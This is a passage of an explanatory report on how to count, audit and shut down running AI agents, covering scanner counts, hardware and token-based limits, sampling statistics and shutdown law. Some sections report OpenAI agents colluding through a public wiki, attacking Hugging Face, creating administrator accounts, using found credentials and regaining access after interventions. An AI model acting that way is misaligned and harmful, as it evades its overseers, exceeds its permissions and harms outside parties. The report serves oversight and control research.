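Censys also found that over 25% of Ollama instances used a port other than 11434, the only one Xu and colleagues tried. If the same proportion held throughout their study, their daily average should rise by at least a third, to about 17,700. Removing decoys would lower it by an unknown amount.

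Even a genuine host may not have a working model. Censys sent two short questions to the models on all 10,600 hosts, and about 1,500 returned an answer to at least one. Some of the others may have been too slow to reply, so 1,500 is a lower limit on the number of hosts that could have run a model for a stranger that day.

### Why counts of OpenClaw differ

Most people who install OpenClaw connect it to a model run by an outside company. A scanner can find only the control page that the owner uses to manage the agent, normally on port 18789. *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, by João Cruz of the security company Bitsight, shows how much the scanning method affects the result. It reports that Bitsight's general scan, which is slow because it covers hundreds of ports and services, found about 350 instances on 27 January 2026. Bitsight then began a daily scan for OpenClaw alone, which took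 only a few hours, and found more than 30,000 distinct instances in 13 days.

Other companies' counts from the same weeks range from 17,500 to over 135,000. The lowest is in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io. SecurityScorecard, whose public dashboard updates every 15 minutes, produced two of the counts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the lower one, and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gives the higher. Censys' first count is in *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026). Two more figures from Censys data, both for March, are in VentureBeat (2026) and on the blog longform.social (2026).

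| Date in 2026 | Scanner | OpenClaw instances |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000, cumulative |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| About 3 February | Hunt.io | Over 17,500 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, at 28,663 addresses |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 |
| 24 March | Censys, in a check by Etay Maor of Cato Networks | About 500,000 |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 |

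Some of the variation is real growth. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week at the end of January. Some also comes from the period counted, since Bitsight's figure covers 13 days and includes instances that had already gone offline, while the Censys figure is for a single date.

The count also depends on how a scanner recognises the software. Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after the program's two earlier names. The project had been renamed OpenClaw the day before the count, so the search missed the new version if its page title had also changed. Scanners may also count different units, such as instances or addresses. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 per address.

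None of this explains why the first of the two March figures is eight times the second, when both come from Censys data a week apart. It is unlikely that nearly 90% of OpenClaw installations disappeared in that week. A simpler explanation would be that the first search was looser and also matched other pages, but nobody can check this without the search terms. The figure of 500,000 is therefore poor evidence of OpenClaw's size, even though it came from a live search of a respected database.

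Maps of these systems need checking too. When OpenClaw first became popular, a map that supposedly showed its instances around the world circulated widely. Cruz noticed that the pattern looked wrong, and the map turned out to show terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

### From hosts to agents

An Ollama host provides a model but not the software that carries out the model's decisions. A model with tool calling can write requests in a format that such software, often on another machine, can execute. SentinelLABS reports that over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, and describes them as able to run code and use external systems, but tool calling alone doesn't let them do either. The 48% therefore shows how many hosts could support an agent. Each of these hosts may have no agent, or may serve twenty that run elsewhere.

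Many hosts are also idle. Bernadett-Shapiro writes that home networks and the major cloud platforms each had about 35% of all Ollama hosts, but that smaller cloud providers had the largest share of hosts with a model running at the time of the scan. Many home users had evidently installed models they weren't using.

OpenClaw is closer to an agent than Ollama is, but its control page can be online while the agent is idle between tasks, and one installation may run several sessions. Adding the Ollama and OpenClaw totals would make the count less accurate, because an OpenClaw agent that uses a model on an Ollama host could be counted twice. The sum would also miss any agent that uses a commercial model through another program.

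All these counts miss machines that refuse incoming connections, just as a crawl of IPFS misses clients. In the Torpig study, only 20.2% of infected machines were publicly accessible, so a scan could have found at most about 37,000 of the 182,800. The researchers could count the rest only because those machines contacted their server. Many OpenClaw owners reportedly use Cloudflare Tunnels, a service that gives them remote access without exposing the program directly, and Censys found no reliable figure for how many do. Comparing two scanners' results by capture and recapture would also miss these machines.

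Most of these errors bias a count of machines in a known direction. Firewalls, tunnels, shared addresses, unusual ports and IPv6, the newer address system, make the count too low. Decoys make it too high, and so do changing addresses when the count covers a long period. If a scanner finishes within hours, removes the decoys and merges addresses that belong to one machine, the result is a lower limit on the number of machines that run the software.

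The number of hosts could overestimate or underestimate the number of running agents. If a scan finds 10,000 genuine hosts, there could be no agents running because every host is idle, or 200,000 because each host serves twenty. To narrow that range, an auditor would need records from the hosts, such as logs of the sessions they served.

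## Setting an upper limit from computing hardware

An AI model occupies memory and computing time on a chip whenever it generates text. An operator's hardware therefore limits how many agents can run at once, even if nobody has registered them and no scanner can reach them. If C is the number of chips and S is the largest number of instances that one chip can serve at the same time, then

N ≤ C × S.

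If a deployment has 1,000 chips and each can serve at most 50 agents, it can't be running more than 50,000 agents. An auditor can establish the number of chips from invoices, site visits or power use. The maximum number of agents per chip is much harder to determine, because the same chip may serve one agent or several hundred.

### How many agents a chip can serve

Large models usually run on many chips, so starting with a whole rack is easier. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how fast racks of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. All the sessions on a rack share the weights, which take up 500 gigabytes. Each session also needs its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the model from reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token. For Kimi K2.6, this cache takes up about 35 kilobytes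 per token.

Epoch AI assumes that each user wants at least 35 tokens a second. Its totals for the 48,000 racks sold by the end of 2025 imply the following limits for an average rack, which has 16.6 terabytes of memory.

| Length of conversation | Cache per session | Sessions that fit in memory | Sessions at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.28 GB | 57,000 | 11,900 |
| 25,000 tokens | 0.88 GB | 18,400 | 3,600 |
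| 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 3,600 | 300 |

Longer conversations reduce the number of sessions that can run at full speed by a factor of 40. At lower speeds, more sessions can run, up to the memory limit. With 57,000 short conversations on one rack, each agent would generate about seven tokens (roughly five words) a second, which is fast enough for many overnight jobs.

Agents also spend time waiting for tools. The Artificial Analysis benchmark simulates waits of up to five seconds, with a median of about one second, but an agent may wait much longer for a large program to compile. An agent that generates text for 20 seconds and then waits for a minute needs the chip only a quarter of the time, so the chip can serve up to four times as many agents. The software can move a waiting agent's cache to ordinary memory or a disk, so the chip's own memory doesn't necessarily prevent this. SemiAnalysis,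 a chip research firm, lists moving the cache as a normal feature of agent workloads.

Benchmarks give a more direct figure for S. According to NVIDIA, its GB300 system can serve 57.5 agents per chip and the older H200 can serve 1.4 when running the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens a second. Better software can raise these figures. Artificial Analysis reports that setups for running DeepSeek V4 Pro improved almost daily after its release, and warns that the H200 may have more room to improve because NVIDIA didn't tune that setup. An auditor should therefore add a generous margin to any benchmark figure.

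### Epoch AI's worldwide estimate

In their October 2026 estimate for Epoch AI, Li and Bye started with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They converted projected shipments for 2025 to 2027 into GB300-equivalent chips, then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each could serve.

One estimate is that, with the most capable models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 employees who each work 40 hours. Dividing by 4.2 gives about 33 million to 167 million agents running at once.

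With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 57 times as many as with a top model. If this figure is based on NVIDIA's 57.5 agents per chip, it implies about 33 million chips. Each chip could then serve one to five agents with a top model. A larger model needs more calculation for each token and may need more memory for each session. AI companies publish little about how much of either their best models need, which may explain part of the wide range.

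The 167 million figure is not an upper limit on the world's agents, because operators could run a model that needs less computing power on the same chips. Even 1.9 billion isn't a strict limit, since smaller models would allow more agents and the calculation leaves out chips made before 2025. But 1.9 billion is probably far more agents than will run, because chips have other uses, such as training models, and construction delays could keep some of them idle. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume that 20% of the computing power serves paying users. Applying that share to 1.9 billion gives 380 million agents.

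### Limits for a single deployment

A company that owns one GB300 rack could run 72 × 57.5 = 4,140 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at the benchmark's speed. If its agents wait for tools three-quarters of the time, the limit rises to as many as 16,560. If the company were capped at 5,000 agents, a regulator could rule out a breach using the first figure but not the second.

The limit is even less certain for a large cluster that uses other chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Project Rainier, an Amazon data-centre campus in Indiana built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. In raw speed, they matched about 470,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, a common unit for comparing hardware. NVIDIA's published results don't cover Trainium2, so an auditor who relies on them has to use figures for other chips instead.

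| Basis for the limit | Calculation | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| H200, which counts as one H100 | 470,000 × 1.4 | 658,000 |
| GB300, counted as 2.53 H100s | 470,000 / 2.53 × 57.5 | 10.7 million |
| Power use, at the GB300's efficiency | 600 megawatts × 61,400 | 36.8 million |

The first two results differ by a factor of 16 for the same cluster. An H100-equivalent measures peak speed at 8-bit calculations, but the number of agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Trainium2 is about as power-efficient as the H200's generation, so the first figure is probably the most realistic. The third is more conservative, and an auditor could calculate it without knowing which chips are in the building.

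All three are far above the 30,000 agents that Anthropic reported on its main internal platform in August 2026. The hardware limit therefore couldn't show whether that number was too low, even if all those agents had run at Project Rainier.

A more accurate chip count would help only slightly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The top of that range is 1.75 times the bottom, far less than the factor of 16 for Project Rainier.

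Hardware limits also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, and its raw computing capacity 2.6-fold. An auditor who updated the number of H100-equivalents but kept last year's figure for agents per H100-equivalent would set the worldwide limit too low by a factor of about 1.8.

### What a token bill shows

An operator that uses an outside company's model may have no AI chips, but it will be billed for tokens. Dividing the monthly token total by the tokens an agent generates in an hour gives the agent-hours, and dividing that by the 720 hours in a 30-day month gives the average number of agents running.

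For example, Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, including the input that models read. Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for each output token, which would mean the models generated about 2.3 trillion tokens. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) uses a speed of 100 tokens a second for leading agents, or 360,000 an hour. At that speed, generating Meta's output tokens would take 6.4 million agent-hours, equivalent to an average of about 8,900 agents running at once. Counting the input tokens as output would make the result 26 times too high.

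If no agent can work faster than 100 tokens a second, this calculation gives a lower limit on the average, because slower agents would need more hours to generate the same tokens. The limit would hold only if agents generated all the tokens, and some of Meta's presumably came from ordinary chats.

An upper limit requires a minimum number of tokens per agent-hour, but an agent can wait hours for a tool without generating any. The operator would have to enforce a minimum, for instance by stopping agents that fall below 10,000 tokens an hour. Meta's 2.3 trillion tokens would then allow at most about 320,000 agents on average, though more could run at busy times.

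Estimates of "digital workers" also use tokens, but they measure work instead of instances. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that companies like OpenAI could deploy about 7 million such workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It began with a rate of 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing this by the 240,000 tokens that a person might "think" in a working day gives about 80 million workers. Dividing it by the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 needed to do a day's worth of human software tasks gives 2.4 million to 24 million. For counting instances, the more relevant figure is 2.2 million, the number of sessions that would produce 19 trillion tokens a day if each generated 100 tokens a second continuously.

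01.me gives a similar total, 6.8 million "AI workers", but for the whole world in early 2026. The two estimates cover very different amounts of hardware, so their similarity doesn't make either more credible.

### Chips missing from the list

A hardware limit applies only to the machines an auditor knows about. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, and the rest of the estimate allows for undetected smuggling. At the H200's rate of 1.4 agents each, 660,000 H100-equivalents could run about 920,000 agents, and the full range could run about 410,000 to 2.2 million.

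Trade records give some independent support for large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap doesn't show where the servers are or what they run.

Errors in the records can be as large as the smuggling. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes an April 2026 correction of an error in NVIDIA chip ownership data, which removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the estimated world total. That is more than the median estimate for all smuggled chips.

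ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's computing power. Adding up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and access to Western cloud services gives about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, while an estimate of what China's AI workloads require gives 2.8 million. The second method involved a lot of guesswork, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

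Chips held by smaller owners leave a bigger gap in the count than smuggled chips do. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. If the five companies' share was unchanged, other owners held about 5.8 million, nearly nine times the median estimate for smuggled chips. An auditor with complete lists from all five companies would then miss more than a quarter of the hardware.

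Even when every owner declares its chips, the declarations don't show who uses the rented ones. Cloud companies own virtually all the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a limit based on what those two companies own would be close to zero. Their cloud partners would have to state how many chips each customer uses. The cloud partners also run some OpenAI and Anthropic models for customers of their own, and the auditor has to decide whose total includes those chips. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without a rule that makes providers identify their customers.

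Home computers are even harder to include because no central list of them exists. Each one may run only a few agents with a small model, but a worldwide limit has to allow for millions of these computers.

Chips limit how many paused agents can resume at the same time, but not how many can exist. The text of a 128,000-token conversation takes up about half a megabyte, so one 20-terabyte disk could hold the conversations of 40 million paused agents. When an agent resumes, the software can rebuild its key-value cache from the text.

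### Using the limit as N_max

A hardware limit can provide N_max, the upper bound on the number of agents that some counting algorithms need. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on what the agents report. But the aggregate-and-broadcast algorithm runs for 4N_max + 1 steps, so a loose limit makes it very slow. The table assumes one step per second.

| Source of N_max | N_max | Time to finish |
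|---|---|---|
| Exact number of agents, if 400 are running | 400 | 27 minutes |
| One GB300 rack, at benchmark speed | 4,140 | 4.6 hours |
| One GB300 rack, allowing for tool waits | 16,560 | 18 hours |
| Project Rainier, using the H200 figure | 658,000 | 30 days |
| Project Rainier, using the GB300 figure | 10.7 million | 16 months |

Choosing the lowest of several limits saves time, but the nodes may stop too early if that limit is below the true number of agents. The limit also has to include paused agents that take part and agents on other machines in the same network, so a limit for one rack is enough only if the whole deployment runs on that rack.

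Neighbour lists need no N_max, so the auditor can instead use the hardware limit to check the count. If the count is 20,000 running agents for a deployment on one GB300 rack, which can serve at most 16,560, some identities may be false or some agents may be running on undeclared machines. The auditor may also have set the limit too low, for example by assuming a larger model than the agents use.

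## What an uncertain count means for audits and shutdown orders

Suppose a court orders an operator to stop every instance of an agent. To confirm that the operator has obeyed, an auditor needs an upper limit of zero on the number still running. The operator's empty register doesn't provide one, because it never covered agents on personal accounts. An internet scan that finds nothing doesn't either, because it can't reach machines behind firewalls. A limit based on the operator's chips would still be in the thousands, because stopping agents doesn't remove the hardware. The order also has to cover paused agents, which could otherwise resume after the audit.

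### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, contains one of the clearest legal definitions of a shutdown. It never became law because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training of such a model and the operation of the model and all its derivatives, as long as the developer controlled them. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, so most agents built on the model would have counted as derivatives.

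The duty is achievable because it covers only the copies the developer controls, but this leaves out the copies that are hardest to find. If a thief took the weights and ran 500 agents on them, the developer could complete a full shutdown while all 500 kept running. The developer would have to report the theft within 72 hours if it increased the risk of catastrophic harm.

SB 1047 would also have required companies that run large computing clusters to be able to shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or operate models. This could have stopped agents outside the developer's control without anyone having to count them. But the requirement covered only customers with enough computing power to train one of the largest models, so it would almost certainly have missed a customer who rented a single rack to run several thousand agents.

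The EU AI Act treats shutdown as a matter of product safety. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require a way for human overseers to interrupt such a system, such as a stop button. The article doesn't specify whether the interruption has to stop one session or every copy. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 3 defines a recall as a measure that aims to get the system back, take it out of service or disable its use. Because this definition depends on the measure's aim and not its result, a measure could count as a recall even if some copies kept running.

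EU privacy law may also restrict the records an auditor would use for a count. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, among the rules that apply to agents alongside the AI Act. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's logs may be personal data.

None of these texts requires anyone to report how many agent instances are running, and no US law from 2025 or 2026 appears to do so. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated on 3 August, shows one enacted law, on sexual images published without consent. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* includes a New York law from February 2025 on "maintaining an artificial intelligence inventory", but that law concerns AI in general, and such an inventory need not count running sessions.

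Two proposals in Congress come closer. The Stop Rogue AI Act, reported on 3 September in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for controlling agents. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would include a continuous inventory of every agent on an organisation's systems and the ability to revoke an agent's access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and deploying agents, but for other organisations the standards would only be guidance.

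The other proposal, a draft by Senator Mark Warner, would create a federal register of companies that provide agents, according to Enterprise DNA's *Senate AI AGENT Act Would Force Agent Providers to Register* (2026). A company would presumably have one entry however many agents it ran.

### What finding no agents can prove

An auditor who can't check every machine may check a random sample. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 hosts at random from the 175,000 Ollama hosts that SentinelLABS recorded, examines each one thoroughly and finds no agents. If a share p of all the hosts had agents, the probability of missing every one of them would be about

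(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

This probability is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper limit is about 0.3% of 175,000, or roughly 525 hosts. Dividing three by the number of hosts checked gives the same 0.3%. The limit applies to hosts, so if each of the 525 served twenty agents, 10,500 agents could remain.

The same sample would work quite well if many hosts had agents. If 500 of the 1,000 sampled hosts had them, the estimate for the whole list would be 87,500 hosts, with a 95% interval from about 82,000 to 93,000. An error of 6% is tolerable for deciding how many inspectors to hire. But an order to stop every agent allows no error, and the sample that found no agents can't rule out that 525 hosts are running them.

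A larger sample lowers the limit slowly. If the auditor checks 10,000 hosts and finds no agents, the limit is about 50 hosts. To be 95% confident that no host has an agent, the auditor would have to check 95% of the list, or 166,250 hosts. With a smaller sample, the chance of missing a single host with agents would be more than 5%.

These limits assume that every host running agents is on the list and is as likely to be sampled as any other host. Anyone who deliberately hides agents breaks this assumption. A machine that refuses incoming connections was never on the list, so it cannot be sampled. If 200 such machines are running agents, the auditor can check all 175,000 listed hosts and still miss all 200. An operator who learns which hosts are in the sample can also move agents off them beforehand, so the auditor should keep the selection secret and check all the sampled hosts at the same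 time.

The calculation also assumes that the check never misses an agent. If agents are between tasks half the time and the check detects only active ones, the limit doubles to about 1,050 hosts.

Auditors also can't check hosts that don't respond. Only about 14,000 of the 175,000 hosts were online at any one time, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 80 that the auditor could reach. Finding no agents on those 80 would put an upper limit of about 3.7%, or roughly 515, on the share of online hosts running agents. It would set no limit for the 161,000 offline hosts, some of which may hold paused agents.

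### Stopping agents without counting them

An operator can stop agents one at a time by finding each session and ending it. A regulator can do something similar if agents carry identifiers. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a regulator receives reports of a financial scam, matches the identifier on the transactions to a particular agent, and asks the company that runs it to shut it down. This works well for a known agent, but stopping every instance this way requires a complete list, and the list may grow while agents are being stopped. If the operator stops 100 agents a minute while the others start 120, it will never finish.

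The alternative is to withdraw something that all the agents need. Suppose a company's agents all use one model, and every request to that model passes through one gateway. If the company closes the gateway, no agent can choose its next step, whether there are 40 agents or 40,000. The auditor can then check that the gateway has answered no requests since noon. For agents that cannot use another model, this check establishes the upper limit of zero that the order requires.

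| What the operator withdraws | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Every agent with no other model | Scripts that agents have already started, and agents that can switch models |
| Credentials | Use of the systems that accept them | The agents themselves, and access through stolen credentials |
| Permissions that lapse | Use of every system that checks them | Agents that don't need those systems |
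| Rented computing power | Everything on the rented machines | Agents on other machines, and saved copies |

Agents' scripts are easy to forget. One agent in the Hugging Face attack had set up a script that posted messages automatically, and the script would have kept running even if access to the model had been blocked.

Revoking agents' credentials requires a count of the credentials rather than of the agents. This is usually easier, because whoever issues the credentials can keep a complete list of them. But agents may also have credentials that nobody gave them. Revoking only the credentials that OpenAI had issued to its agents would have left in place the Hugging Face credentials the agents had found and the administrator accounts they had created.

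Permissions that expire are safer because they end even if no message reaches the agent. If each permission lasts five minutes and the operator stops all renewals at noon, all of them will have expired by 12:05, including those held by agents the operator has forgotten. The databases and tools must check the expiry time themselves, since a modified agent could ignore it.

An auditor can test these methods before an emergency. For example, they could start 300 test agents across a company's services, ask the company to carry out a shutdown, and check whether all 300 stop. If they do, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar agents that would survive is about 1%. In a company with 30,000 agents, about 300 could still survive within that limit, so the auditor would also need the gateway's records.

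Withdrawing access from every agent also stops the useful ones. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. An operator that hasn't recorded where its agents work can't tell whether closing the gateway will interrupt a hospital or a power company. Operators therefore need a list of critical uses even if they don't need a count of their agents.

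### What OpenAI's interventions achieved

An outsider can conclude little from the fact that agents have stopped posting. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents used a public wiki to share answers. According to collusion.wiki, addresses belonging to OpenAI's staff first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents had edited it on 26 of the previous 30 days, but stopped on 22 June. The group behind collusion.wiki thinks OpenAI probably intervened, but doesn't know how.

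Agents edited the wiki again on 1 and 2 July, so a declaration on 30 June that they were gone would have been wrong, whether the later edits came from surviving agents or new ones. The gap in wiki edits before then also didn't show whether agents were using other channels.

The timeline on collusion.wiki also describes two responses inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. A security alert flagged unusual network activity, but staff traced it to evaluations and decided they didn't need to stop the run. The agents then overloaded OpenAI's package server, the software library where they were leaving messages, and OpenAI rebuilt it. Rebuilding a server can interrupt the agents' communication, but it doesn't cut off their access to the model. About 700 agents later attacked Hugging Face.

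A shutdown also has to deal with whatever agents leave behind, because stopping every running agent doesn't remove it. For example, later OpenAI agents used stored material left by earlier ones to regain administrator access.

### When agents have their own weights

Withdrawing access to a model doesn't stop agents that have their own copy of it. Hu and Rong give the example of a desktop computer, a Mac Mini, running a model with 27 billion parameters. The agent on that machine needs no gateway, and no cloud company can switch it off. The company that released the weights can't recall them either, because users make and share modified copies within days.

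Hu and Rong argue that when regulators intervene, owners can move their agents from a cloud company to local machines or anonymous computing markets. An order that gives a month's notice may therefore lead some owners to move their agents out of regulators' reach before it takes effect.

Regulators can still restrict what a local agent does. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and other services could refuse agents without a trusted identifier, though an agent might get around this by using a website as a person would. Hu and Rong cite research which found that US sanctions on Tornado Cash sharply reduced its transactions because other companies complied, even though the service itself kept running. A regulator that cut off local agents in the same way could reasonably claim to have reduced the harm they do, but not to have stopped every instance, which would require finding the machines.

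### Whether overseers need the number

Supporters of the Stop Rogue AI Act argue that oversight has to start with an inventory. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer quotes Wei Chen of the network company Infoblox as saying, "Securing AI agents starts with knowing they exist". Mike Lawler, the bill's Republican sponsor, objects to proposals to pause AI development on similar grounds. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* quotes him as saying that a pause "does not inventory the agents already on a hospital network".

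The best argument for this view is that nobody can assess the risk of an agent they don't know about. The Hugging Face investigation supports this, since investigators would have missed most of the attack if they had stopped at OpenAI's first selection of transcripts. The number of agents can also be a danger in itself. Chan and colleagues note that a vast number of agents moving money quickly could crash a market, even though one agent doing so may be harmless.

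Some of the bill's supporters would gain from it. Infoblox particularly welcomes standards based on the domain name system (the internet's address book), which is central to its business. This doesn't undermine the argument, but it may help explain why discovery gets so much more attention than what agents can do once found.

The opposing view is that overseers should track what agents are authorised to do, which systems they can reach and how much harm they could cause. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) make a strong case for setting priorities by risk, though they don't reject inventories. They argue that recording everything every agent does is too expensive, and that an agent that summarises meetings needs far less monitoring than one that checks loan applications.

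Their evidence includes an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026. An accurate count would have included this agent without showing that it was dangerous. They also report that the share of agents' tools that can take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The risk from agents could therefore have grown considerably even if their number had stayed the same.

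*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which one agent ran a vending machine and lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. Limiting the discounts would have helped more than knowing that only one agent was running.

Monitoring by risk, like an inventory, misses agents that run outside the system it covers. Srikumar and Nguyen praise an Anthropic system that reduced the extra computation needed for its safety checks from 23% to about 1%. It runs a light check on all traffic and a more intensive one only on traffic that looks risky. This works because all the traffic passes through Anthropic's system, so an agent that runs elsewhere gets neither check.

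Sampling is no substitute for complete coverage when the aim is to find a rare agent. Cybersecurity teams sometimes record only one in every 1,000 packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. That is enough to measure heavy traffic, but if an agent sends only 100 packets, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains none of them.

The disagreement depends largely on whether agents can gain access that nobody has granted them. If they can't, an unlisted agent can do little damage to the systems of a company that controls its credentials and permissions. The Hugging Face attack shows that some agents can gain such access, so finding them is important too. Even so, a company with limited resources should probably start by controlling access. It can list the credentials it has issued and make them expire, whereas an inventory of agents may never be complete.

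Gottheimer's comparison of agents to cars supports this order of priorities. He told IANS that agents should have something equivalent to a licence plate. Plates let the police identify a car's owner, but they don't show how many cars are on the road at a given moment, and road safety mostly doesn't depend on that number.

### Which decisions each figure supports

Where the number does matter, an uncertain count can still be enough to settle some questions. The table assumes that a regulator has capped a deployment at 1,000 simultaneous agents.

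| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit of 1,200 | The operator broke the cap | How many more agents there were |
| Upper limit of 900 | The operator kept to the cap | Whether any agents were running |
| Estimate of 950, with a 95% interval from 870 to 1,030 | How many staff an inspection needs | Whether the operator kept to the cap |
| Lower limit of one after a shutdown | The shutdown failed | How many agents remain |
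| Upper limit of zero after a shutdown | No agents are running | Whether paused agents can resume |

An estimate can support a finding against an operator if it is far enough above the cap. With an estimate of 1,400 and an interval of 1,250 to 1,550, a breach is very likely if the sampling assumptions hold. The operator will probably dispute those assumptions, so a regulator that wants to impose a fine should try to obtain a lower limit from logs. If the logs show 1,200 separate identifiers active at the same moment, the operator has to explain them.

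Investigators need a complete list of agents, but an upper limit on the total can help them judge how many are missing from their list. If they have identified 1,196 agents and can show that there were no more than 1,200, at most four are missing. An estimate of 1,200 doesn't justify closing the investigation, because the true number could be higher.

When the count is uncertain, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the cap is 1,000 agents and an auditor can establish only that between 700 and 1,300 were running. The operator avoids a penalty if the regulator has to prove a breach, but not if the operator has to prove compliance. Requiring the regulator to prove a breach rewards poor record-keeping, because without the operator's logs it is very hard to show that the cap was exceeded. Requiring operators to prove compliance gives them a reason to keep a good register,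 but it will also penalise some that stayed within the cap and can't prove it.
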